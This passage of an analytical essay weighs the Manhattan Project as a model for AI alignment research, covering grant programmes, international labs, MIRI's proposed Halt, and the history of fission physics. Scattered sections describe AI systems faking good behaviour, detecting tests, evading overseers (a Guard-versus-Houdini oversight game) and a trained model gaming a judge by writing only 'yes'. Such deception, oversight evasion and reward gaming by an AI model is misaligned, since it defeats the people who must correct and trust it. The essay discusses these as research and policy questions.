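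The last assumption is that researchers can measure alignment. Großmann objects that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that people tend to reconstruct them after something goes wrong. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its makers wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judged by results would have to relabel the old system as misaligned.

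He proposes fixing the target in advance, much as a court judges negligence by what a person could have known at the time. OpenAI and METR already define misalignment as unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it does harm. Investigators can count such behaviour, so alignment is at least partly measurable. But the count would not show that a system will behave well when its situation changes. The Trinity test left no comparable doubt about whether the bomb worked.

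### Whether the framing speeds up deployment

Friederich and Dung also argue that the Manhattan Project framing may bias public debate and decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. The bomb project had an end point, and people who expect alignment to have one may see less reason to slow down before reaching it. A company that announced it had solved alignment would then have a reason to release its systems.

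That release could be dangerous even if the announcement was honest. Großmann argues that well-aligned systems can form a badly behaved group, and cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. Competition between such systems, or institutions' responses to them, could also do harm that no test of a single model would reveal.

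There is little evidence that the framing has this effect, and some evidence suggests the opposite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann quotes this as an example of treating alignment as something that people can solve once and for all. Friederich and Dung criticise the same framing, which the institute uses to demand a halt.

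The people who have called for a crash programme are divided too. Hammond and Rosenblatt fit the claim well, but Colbourn and the Salon writer both saw the appeal of a halt. They disagree about what should happen until somebody solves alignment. Hammond sees the unsolved problem as a reason to build stronger systems and study them, while Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to stop.

Friederich and Dung say only that the metaphor may have this effect on society, and a survey experiment would test that better than the arguments of a few writers. Researchers could describe alignment to one group as a problem awaiting a solution and to another as a risk that needs constant management, then ask both how quickly companies should release new systems.

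In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, makes the related argument that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it ahead of questions such as democratic governance. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, $336 million from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy for alignment-focused safety research, and the UK's Alignment Project, which several governments support. These examples show that alignment attracts money, but not that democratic governance would have received it otherwise.

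### Companies in place of a state

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison because of who is in charge. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he argues that people turn to history in uncertain times because the familiar stories end reassuringly, and that they mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima. He thinks the comparison hides how new the situation is, above all in its economics. He contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with a race driven by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

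Tooze's column in the *Financial Times* adds that the wartime project was a model of state-run industrial policy and opened an era of publicly funded research. AI came out of Silicon Valley after research budgets had shifted from the public to the private sector. Its leading figures are entrepreneurs with enormous conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, people suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own position. Tooze acknowledges similar motives in the nuclear age. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, and he notes that private contractors, who received much of it, worked to keep Washington alarmed.

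Tooze describes the existing race, while Hammond proposed a replacement for it. Someone who accepts everything Tooze says about greed and debt might want a public programme all the more. But his account counts against a programme that only hands out research money, because the companies would still have the same reasons to hurry. It also suggests that a state-run effort would face strong opposition, since he thinks the Trump administration and Elon Musk are hostile to the kind of public science that the Manhattan Project began.

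Gibbons also thinks analysts have paid too little attention to some parts of the nuclear analogy, including the Manhattan Project framing, and that a closer look shows the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She finds the analogy useful in one respect, as a warning against giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. The harm from a model comes later, though, when people use it for malicious ends.

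Alignment research may not prevent that kind of harm. A model that did exactly what its user intended would help a criminal as well as anyone else, unless its makers had aligned it with something other than the user's wishes. Gibbons's argument is therefore less relevant to how much a government spends on alignment than to whether it rushes the spending and leaves decisions about release with whoever makes them now.

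Martin and Halina see one real similarity between AI and the bomb, and it supports this worry. The Manhattan Project's scientists built what they set out to build and then had little say over its use. A group of them in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it anyway. Researchers who solved the technical part of alignment could end up in the same position.

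Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as an alternative analogy. It grew piecemeal, began in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. If alignment is like that, the work would consist largely of standards and inspections, with many operators and no single moment of success. Such a programme could still be very large. The weakness of this comparison is that engineers can repair a grid after a blackout, whereas advocates of a crash programme fear a failure that nobody could repair.

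## The case for a large programme built differently

Many people who accept these criticisms still want far more work on alignment, but not as a single secret project under one manager. Some would spread grants across many independent groups, and some would build an open international laboratory. Others would first stop the most dangerous AI development, because alignment may take longer than a race allows.

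### Grants to many groups

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The last two also offered computing resources so academics could run experiments they could not normally afford.

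Applicants had to address one of two problems set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, either how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, or how to design a system that does not try. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 awards, so fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded.

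The winners have little in common. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what a system should remember and forget. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. Bengio's LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Another grant pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen to work full time for two years on whether models can detect that they are being tested.

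Seven advisers oversee the project, including Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI became a funder in February 2026 with a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). Contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI says its money has no influence on which projects win funding.

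OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company funds research it does not direct because today's main methods may stop working as systems become more capable. The field would then need ideas that had developed separately from those of the big companies. This argument for hedging works only if the separate ideas do not all fail for the same reason.

Small grants also suit a field in which funders cannot yet recognise the best work. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $250,000 to a side project run by students. The project grew into MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts among the funder's most important grantees. Groves, with his single goal, would probably have turned the students down. This is only one example, and funders tend to remember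 their successes, so it is weak evidence.

The main advantage of this model is that work can start before anyone settles what alignment is. Economists, physicists and computer scientists can each pursue their own account of the problem, and a wrong account wastes one grant instead of the whole budget. In exchange, the funder gives up command over the researchers. The AI Security Institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying a failing project, but it cannot order two teams to merge or move a good scientist to a more urgent question.

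It also gives up scale and speed. The average award is about £450,000, enough for a small team. Applications closed in September 2025, and the AI Security Institute announced the winners five months later. It promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. By then the programme had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

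### Urgency and access to the strongest models

Much of the case that grants are not enough comes from people who ran the Alignment Project. In June 2026 Irving and colleagues from the institute's alignment team joined researchers from the non-profit Timaeus to found Resolution, which aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They still think small groups and universities will do great research, but they doubt it will come quickly enough.

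The founders argue, in part, that if separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, the groups will have very few chances to learn from one another. The founders' work shows what such exchanges can add. Timaeus studies how neural networks learn, which may reveal when in training to intervene but cannot determine what behaviour to aim for. Irving's group studies scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. That could supply the aim, but the researchers need to know what habits a model is likely to pick up in training.

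They also worry about access to the strongest models, which companies increasingly keep to themselves for a time and may share only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. A large organisation can spread that cost over many projects, while a team with a £450,000 grant cannot. When OpenAI announced its own grant, it acknowledged that research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing is often difficult for independent researchers.

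Coefficient Giving accepted the argument and gave the new organisation $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total for all its grantees. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, so grants can be made quickly, although judging one well-known team is easier than judging 800 applications.

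Resolution concentrates talent as the Manhattan Project did, but without a single goal. Its research directors will choose their own topics and staff. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, and partly so that they can speak out if they find that alignment is very hard. But experienced researchers are scarce, and the founders admit that their hiring may make it harder to start other groups.

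A non-profit also cannot make a company hand over a model. The founders note that a company may be unable to share one if someone else has a say in who gets access. A state could compel access, as Samuel Hammond's joint venture would, and this is the best argument for government involvement over philanthropy alone. But compelling access does not require a single project. A law could oblige companies to admit approved outside researchers, who would keep their separate methods and funders. Security would still limit how many groups could qualify, so such a law would probably favour a few large organisations over 60 small ones.

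### An open international project

Even the writer who proposed the San Francisco Project in Salon wanted it to take inspiration from CERN and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral, 2024) calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy because it encourages countries to hoard AI and think only about its risks. Coral wants universities, national laboratories and companies around the world to develop AI's benefits together.

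Congress allocated $3.8 billion to the Human Genome Project between 1988 and 2003, and Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, credits this spending with $796 billion in economic impact. That suggests public research can pay off without holding back private companies. It is weaker evidence about safety, and a 15-year timeline would be a problem for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

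The genome project also shared an advantage of the bomb project, a goal that everyone understood. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* argues that AI safety lacks two features of big science, shared infrastructure like CERN's and a shared goal like building a bomb or sequencing the genome. Using the genome project as the model instead of the Manhattan Project therefore removes the secrecy and the weapon, but AI safety would still lack a shared goal.

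One proposal avoids this with a narrower task. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne call for public money for an open map of the brain's wiring. They hope the circuits behind human drives will offer clues to designing better rewards for AI systems, since current training seems to shape outward behaviour and leave hidden goals untouched. Companies are unlikely to pay for a map that anyone could use. Researchers would know when they had finished it, as they did with the genome, but nobody knows how much it would help with alignment.

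CERN is a better model for a field without an agreed goal, because many research groups use the same expensive machines to answer different questions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a "CERN for AI" in Geneva in 2017, but the idea is still ambiguous, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. It could mean pooling resources to train the most powerful models, build useful applications or do basic safety research.

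The most detailed European design tries to do all of these. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes one research hub and one to five separate computing centres, with partners from outside the European Union. The laboratory would be as open as it responsibly could be, with security where necessary. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* puts research on interpretability and reliability first, followed by scaling up the most promising approaches. Programme directors would have great freedom to fund outside teams, as they do at the American defence research agency ARPA, while permanent staff worked in-house.

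Unlike the Manhattan Project, such a laboratory would let outsiders check its work, and it would give other countries less reason to fear it. It would also pool more money and computing power than any university has. But member governments would have to share control, and a laboratory that publishes openly cannot easily study dangerous models. Sorting work into security levels would help, but the laboratory would lose the openness that made it attractive.

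Getting governments to agree on research priorities seems possible. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met to discuss what became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). However, the sources it drew on defined and classified the problems differently. A looser arrangement may be easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national AI safety institutes could specialise, with one working on interpretability, for example, and another on biological risks.

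It would be much harder to agree on a laboratory with real power. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage likes the idea of a CERN for AI but thinks its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and nations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours an international project with a monopoly on developing general AI. That would keep the Manhattan Project's command and scale but put several countries in charge. The companies and countries now ahead would have to give up their lead.

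Without a monopoly or a pause, an open laboratory may have little influence. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the companies, and that the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. The laboratory could still discover general principles, but it could not easily check whether they held for the newest models.

### Stopping first

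In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose starting with enforcement. They belong to the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and speak only for that team. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Because building it would not commit anyone to using it, they hope to win over people who doubt that AI will escape control but worry about terrorists or rival states.

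They also expect governments will need to use it. Under what they call a Halt, countries would stop developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers had good reason to think work could resume without catastrophe. Training such a system takes many thousands of specialised chips, so governments could track the chips and monitor the data centres that hold them. Less risky uses, such as narrow AI systems for biology and medicine, could continue.

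The argument depends on how long alignment will take. Barnett and Scher think it may take decades and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. Developers in a race have little time to notice problems, let alone solve them, so racing "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". Van Merwijk also said the field lacks a roadmap, but Barnett and Scher add that companies or governments may build superintelligence before the field is ready unless somebody stops them.

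They compare the Halt with three other futures, including a US national project that races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The other two are the present light regulation and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Their ratings of the risks are these:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
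|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the two researchers' own judgements, and they give no numbers. They rate the danger of losing control as high under both a national project and light regulation, so in their view moving AI development into government hands would not reduce that danger much. They think a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but would make war more likely, because rivals such as China might speed up their own work or attack the American project.

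Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, any one of which would defeat its purpose. For instance, the United States could lose its lead, or its leaders could use the technology to seize power. The failure most relevant to alignment would come from using AI systems to do AI research at great speed. The project might produce a misaligned system without knowing it, because an advanced system could fake good behaviour convincingly.

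This verdict concerns a race for superintelligence, so it applies only partly to a crash programme on alignment. It counts fairly strongly against Hammond's plan, because he wanted the government to train models well beyond those on the market. It counts less against a programme that studies existing models, although such a programme would not slow the companies.

Barnett and Scher see some use in centralisation. If a national project had already absorbed the leading companies, a government that later decided to halt development would have fewer developers to stop. The project could then work on the technology needed to enforce a halt. This would require its leaders to recognise the danger in time, so Barnett and Scher want governments to work out the warning signs in advance.

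A halt would deliberately give up the speed of the Manhattan Project and delay the benefits of AI, but it would give researchers time to find problems that nobody has yet thought of. It would keep the project's reliance on command, though Groves had authority over one country's programme and a lasting halt would have to bind every country able to build advanced AI. It would also keep some secrecy, because governments would need to stop the most powerful models and training methods from spreading. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might eventually develop advanced AI together, slowly, in a project like CERN.

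They admit that their plan would be hard to carry out, and that governments could abuse central control of computing power. Better training methods would also let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips, so a halt might become harder to enforce each year. The bills from Sanders and Casar would attempt an American pause, which could work for a short time because most leading developers are in the United States. A halt lasting decades would also need China to take part.

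## What physicists knew about fission before the money came

Critics who say alignment isn't ready for a Manhattan Project also claim that the bomb's builders started from finished science. Martin and Halina argue that the hard scientific work came before the project, which only had to apply it. The dates partly support them. Physicists had a usable theory of fission before the government spent much money on it, but the theory was very new, and some of the numbers a bomb depended on were still uncertain in 1945.

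### From a misread experiment to a theory

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, the first person to artificially turn one element into another, dismissed hopes of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine", according to Gosling. Experimenters were then firing charged particles at atomic nuclei, which repelled them, and even fast particles hit a nucleus directly only about once in a million tries. Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

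James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932 (Martin and Halina incorrectly give 1930). Neutrons made better projectiles than charged particles because a nucleus does not repel them. Fermi began bombarding elements with neutrons in 1934 and split uranium without realizing it. Some scientists thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium, others noticed that the products behaved like much lighter ones, and Fermi himself was unsure. They argued about it until Hahn and Strassmann's experiment in December 1938.

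Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, soon worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch how much energy the splitting released. Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States in January 1939, and that year he and John Wheeler developed a theory of fission at Princeton that treated the nucleus rather like a drop of liquid. Physicists also knew that a splitting uranium nucleus usually gave off two neutrons, but not whether those neutrons could keep a reaction going, or in which isotope, or form, of uranium. By March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235. Fermi had guessed that they split the common uranium-238.

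This made nuclear power look possible, but a bomb would need a reaction driven by fast neutrons, and nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to test whether the isotope could sustain one. In 1939 Fermi had seen "little proof that we were not pursuing a chimera". Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, calculated in March 1940 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 or less might be enough for a bomb. Their work led to the MAUD Committee's report in 1941.

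American reviewers were slower to conclude that a bomb was feasible. The physicist Arthur Compton led the National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the research in 1941. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the committee's main concern that spring was whether "present scientific knowledge" and the chance of useful applications justified more money and more pressure. The members wanted a more vigorous effort, but they discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons. By November they had changed their minds and called a powerful bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

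Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who took part in the work, quoted that passage in the government's public account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He judged that by the end of 1941 physicists understood the general theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction almost completely, and that only "the numerical constants and technological possibilities" remained uncertain. He also admitted that they had not yet produced a chain reaction or separated any appreciable amount of uranium-235, and had made only minute amounts of plutonium.

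The early fission research was cheap. Private foundations paid for most of the university work in 1939 and 1940, and the government contracts that followed were small. One Chicago group worked for most of 1941 on a contract of $9,500. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, received $400,000 for separating uranium in December 1941. Roosevelt approved $500 million a year later, 26 days after Fermi's chain reaction. Martin and Halina are therefore right that the physics came before the money, although fission was known for only the last four years of the half-century of physics they refer to.

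### Reducing the question to a few numbers

Physicists knew from theory what to measure. Whether a chain reaction continues depends on what happens to the neutrons. Some escape, and uranium or impurities absorb others without fission. The rest cause new fissions, which release more neutrons. Physicists could combine the likelihood of each outcome into a single number, k, the ratio of new neutrons to the neutrons that started the process. If 100 neutrons produce 105, k is 1.05 and the reaction continues, but if they produce 99, it dies out. Smyth wrote that the "whole success or failure" of the project depended on this number.

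Fermi's group could estimate k without a working reactor. In the summer of 1941 they built a cubic stack of graphite, about eight feet on each side, containing some seven tons of uranium oxide. The stack was far too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source near the bottom, counted the neutrons at points throughout the stack, and compared the counts with those from a stack without uranium. From the comparison they calculated k for an infinitely large stack of the same pattern. That autumn Fermi reported a value of about 0.87. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but nobody could be sure it would pass 1.

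According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*, Fermi's full-sized pile in Chicago reached the critical point in December 1942, somewhat sooner than his team had expected. They had planned a sphere but stopped building while the top was still flat. The theory had let them predict the pile's behavior fairly accurately from measurements of a much smaller one.

As early as 1940, physicists could in principle calculate a bomb's critical size, the amount of uranium at which a chain reaction just sustains itself. But the measured constants were so uncertain that their answers differed widely, according to the Smyth Report's *CHAPTER II. Statement Of The Problem*, hosted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Estimates commonly ran from one to a hundred kilograms, and in November 1941 Compton's committee could narrow this only to between two and a hundred. Its members knew the main reason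 was that they lacked a good measurement of how readily uranium-235 captures fast neutrons, which they could not get without more of the separated metal.

### How long a bomb would take

Leaving aside the time needed to build a plant, the schedule came down to the division that a reader of van Merwijk's post described:

time to a bomb = material needed ÷ material produced per year

A plant making ten kilograms a year would take one year to make enough for a bomb if a bomb needs ten kilograms, and ten years if it needs a hundred. The same reader added that success after a hundred years would rightly have counted as failure.

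On October 5, 1942, Groves met Compton and about fifteen of his senior scientists in Chicago. In an interview in the Nuclear Museum's collection, he recalled that they went through the equations on a blackboard for the amount of material a bomb would need, and that he asked how accurate their estimate was. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoirs, he writes that he expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 per cent and "was horrified" to hear that the figure was right within a factor of ten. An estimate of a hundred pounds could mean anything from ten pounds to a thousand, and he compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

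The scientists meant that their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. If their best estimate had been ten kilograms, the true amount could have been anywhere from one to 100 kilograms, and the same plant might have needed anywhere from five weeks to ten years to produce it.

In 1940, a single spectrometer, the laboratory instrument that separated uranium isotopes by weight, would have taken 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235. By December 1941, Lawrence could collect about a millionth of a gram an hour. At that rate, one gram would take about 114 years, and ten kilograms would take more than a million years.

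But money could change the rate of production, unlike the amount a bomb needs. By the end of 1941 physicists had also shown on a laboratory scale that other methods of separation worked about as well as theory predicted. They could therefore estimate that a plant making a kilogram a day would need thousands of stages of equipment and cost tens of millions of dollars. The estimates were rough, because engineers had solved almost none of the practical problems. Still, at a kilogram a day, even a hundred kilograms would take only a little over three months, and a government could pay for a plant large enough to make up for a bad estimate.

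In July 1943, Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates, as Gosling recounts. Groves suspected that the estimate might come down again, but he agreed to double the size of the electromagnetic plant. If that also doubled the output, producing enough material for a bomb would take one and a half times as long as expected, instead of three times.

The estimates moved up and down throughout the project's early years:

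| Date | Who made the estimate | Uranium-235 needed | When they expected a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1940 | Physicists in general | 1 to 100 kg | No firm date |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 10 kg | In about two years |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg | In three or four years |
| March 1942 | Bush | Perhaps less than predicted | Possibly in 1944 |
| Summer 1942 | Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley | About twice the estimate of six months earlier | No new date |
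| December 1942 | Bush | No new figure | Possibly in the first half of 1945 |
| July 1943 | Oppenheimer at Los Alamos | Three times earlier estimates | No new date |

The Academy's forecast proved accurate. The Trinity test came three years and eight months after its report, and Bush's December 1942 forecast was only about two weeks too early. Some of this was luck. The Academy's members said they could estimate the time "only very roughly", the MAUD Committee was too optimistic, and DuPont's managers thought in the autumn of 1942 that the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low. But they could all argue about the schedule in terms of the same few quantities, and they had reason to revise it when new measurements came in.

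German physicists had much the same theory. An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, well within the American range, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the German physicists, gave figures from ten kilograms to several tons, depending on the occasion. Settled theory was not enough to produce a bomb. Germany also needed a coherent plan and a great deal of industry, and it had neither available for this work.

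### The surprises of 1944

The theory left a good deal open. When the Army took over in June 1942, nobody had yet made plutonium in a reactor. Glenn Seaborg had identified it at Berkeley in early 1941, using a particle accelerator, so Groves overstated the case when he wrote that there was no experimental proof that uranium would turn into plutonium. Experts also misjudged which production methods would work. When Smyth suggested separating uranium on a large scale with magnets, members of the Uranium Committee told him that this had already been investigated and was impossible. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge later used that method.

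The most dramatic surprise came at Hanford's first large reactor, the B Reactor. Its design came from an "extremely slender volume of research", most of it barely a year old, according to the ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor*. Fermi put in the first piece of fuel on September 13, 1944. Shortly after midnight on September 27, the reactor began running at a higher power than any before it. Gosling reports that the operators were elated until the power began to fall about three hours later. By the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. The next morning it started up again by itself.

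B Reactor shut down because xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up until it stopped the chain reaction. Once the reactor was off, the xenon decayed and the reaction could begin again. Fermi and his colleagues worked all night and calculated that xenon was responsible, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. The Department of Energy calls the effect unexpected, but Wheeler had warned that neutron-absorbing fission products could poison the reaction.

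Bankoff (2004), who worked on the Manhattan Project, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* how close the project came to losing the reactor. The designers had calculated from measured constants that it would need about 1,500 channels of fuel to start. That was nearly correct, which was remarkable because they had taken all their measurements at or near zero power. Once running, the reactor produced xenon, which absorbed neutrons, and keeping it running steadily took about 1,950 channels. It had about 2,000 because DuPont's engineers had added a margin of one third, as chemical engineers normally did.

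Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led the design, with the reactor's extra capacity, while the Atomic Heritage Foundation credits another DuPont engineer, George Graves. Some of the scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious, according to Gosling. Had DuPont built only what the calculation required, the reactor would have been useless. The theory was good enough to explain the failure overnight, but the habits of engineers who did not fully trust it saved the reactor. Critics who stress how solid the physics was tend to leave this out.

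The plutonium surprise had come a few months earlier. Seaborg's first samples came from an accelerator, and he had warned that plutonium left for long in a reactor would probably absorb extra neutrons. Some of it would then become plutonium-240, the impurity that ruled out the simpler bomb design. Measurements on plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed the impurity, and on July 17, 1944, the project gave up that design, according to Gosling. This problem was much harder to fix than the reactor's, since extra capacity would not have helped. Seaborg had foreseen from theory what might go wrong, but that did not guarantee another design would work.

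People remember the warnings that came true, so it is easy to overrate them. Others did not come true. In November 1942, for example, Groves spent several days satisfying himself that Fermi's reaction would not run out of control in the middle of Chicago, and that British doubts about making plutonium in a reactor were unfounded. But in both cases, as with xenon and plutonium-240, physicists could say what might go wrong and how to check for it.

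### Surprise with a theory and without one

From 1934 to 1938, physicists worked without such a theory. Fermi's uranium experiment produced fission, but better measurements of the products would not have helped someone who was looking only for heavier elements. Physicists had no number like k whose unexpected value would have let them see that something was missing. When the B Reactor later failed, they knew how many neutrons it should have had, so they could look for whatever was absorbing the missing ones.

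A government that decided in 1936 to build an atomic bomb could not have estimated how long it would take, because it would not have known what material it needed, let alone how much. It would probably have bought larger accelerators. It might have sped up the discovery of fission by chance, since more laboratories would have been bombarding uranium, but nobody could have planned for that.

Physicists' understanding of fission improved gradually. Smyth thought that by the summer of 1940, about eighteen months after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, they could state the problem fairly clearly but were still far from being able to answer it. Advocates of a crash programme on alignment can take some encouragement from how quickly a confused field became able to plan. But a few small university groups brought about that change through a discovery that nobody had commissioned, on budgets that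 would not have paid for a single building at Oak Ridge.

Alignment researchers would be roughly where physicists were in 1940 if they could name the quantities that success depends on and agree on how to measure them. To match the physicists of late 1942, they would have to measure something in a small system, use it to predict how a much larger one would behave, and then build the larger one and find that the prediction was right, as Fermi did with his graphite cube.

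## What researchers know about alignment in 2026

Alignment researchers have a few partial theories, but no tested theory that predicts from measurable quantities whether a design will work. Physicists had such a theory for chain reactions by the end of 1942. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this gap matters, because engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them.

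### Systems grown without a theory of minds

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that early AI researchers tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition, and that most of their successors have stopped trying. Instead, they train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which produces powerful systems without showing much about how those systems work. Soares described this as growing minds. He thought interpretability researchers were laying a foundation for a future science of artificial minds, but that without such a science the prospects for aligning systems smarter than people were "quite dim".

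Soares wanted a theory of cognition because a very capable system will eventually face choices it never had in the laboratory, and only a theory can predict what it will do then. Even a good theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, and only small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, hinted at its limits. But anyone who relied on it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. Soares thought AI was nowhere near having a theory even as good as Newton's, since no theory of cognition accurately predicts all the laboratory data.

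Some readers thought Soares's idea of science was too narrow. One said his post sounded like a claim that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes, and argued that a definition of science that excluded AI for being inelegant would exclude chemistry too. A defender of Soares replied that elegance was beside the point, because developers have no way, elegant or not, to predict or explain what a particular system does. The defender thought machine learning was closer to "ancient culinary arts and medicine" than to modern chemistry.

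Another reader brought up the Wright brothers, who began with the published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own. They solved the control problem once they had a glider good enough to practise on. If alignment is similar, researchers need capable systems to study before they can have a theory, which is also why Hammond wanted the government to build them. The reader contrasted this with a popular telling in which the brothers succeeded because they worked on steering while their rivals added engines and crashed. That version suggests nearly the opposite, that alignment should come before capabilities. A further reader noted that the comparison is weaker in one respect, because AI developers can go much further than the Wrights could without understanding in detail what they are building.

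Making a network behave safely may also not require understanding it fully. An engineer can keep a boiler safe by watching its pressure, without tracking individual molecules of steam. One reader argued that developers need a design and a training plan that reliably produce a few large-scale properties, and that this is much easier than understanding a network well enough to rewrite it as an efficient machine. Another pointed out that skill does not automatically make a system resist shutdown, since KataGo, a program that plays Go extremely well, does nothing to stop people from shutting it down. Someone replied that KataGo has no model of what a shutdown is.

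The most useful example came from a reader who had trained a language model using a second model as the judge. The judge answered yes-or-no questions about each piece of text, and it was more likely to answer "yes" when the text contained the word "yes". The trained model first became a little more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and finally wrote nothing else. The reader understood the fault and described four fixes without a theory of minds. But the fault was visible, and nobody was hurt while the reader worked on it. The usual fix is to stop training before the collapse, but the reader rejected it because the model has already started to learn the wrong thing by then. Another is to average the trained model with the original, which the reader thought would obviously not work for a superintelligence.

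The two sides differ mainly over whether developers will be able to see and correct their mistakes. If they will, knowledge like a cook's can improve with practice. But if developers might not recover from their first serious mistake, they need to predict it, and the replies to Soares offer no way to do that.

### A formula for oversight

The closest thing to Fermi's k is a set of formulas for how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the system trying to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which the result depends on the gap between the two ratings:

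chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

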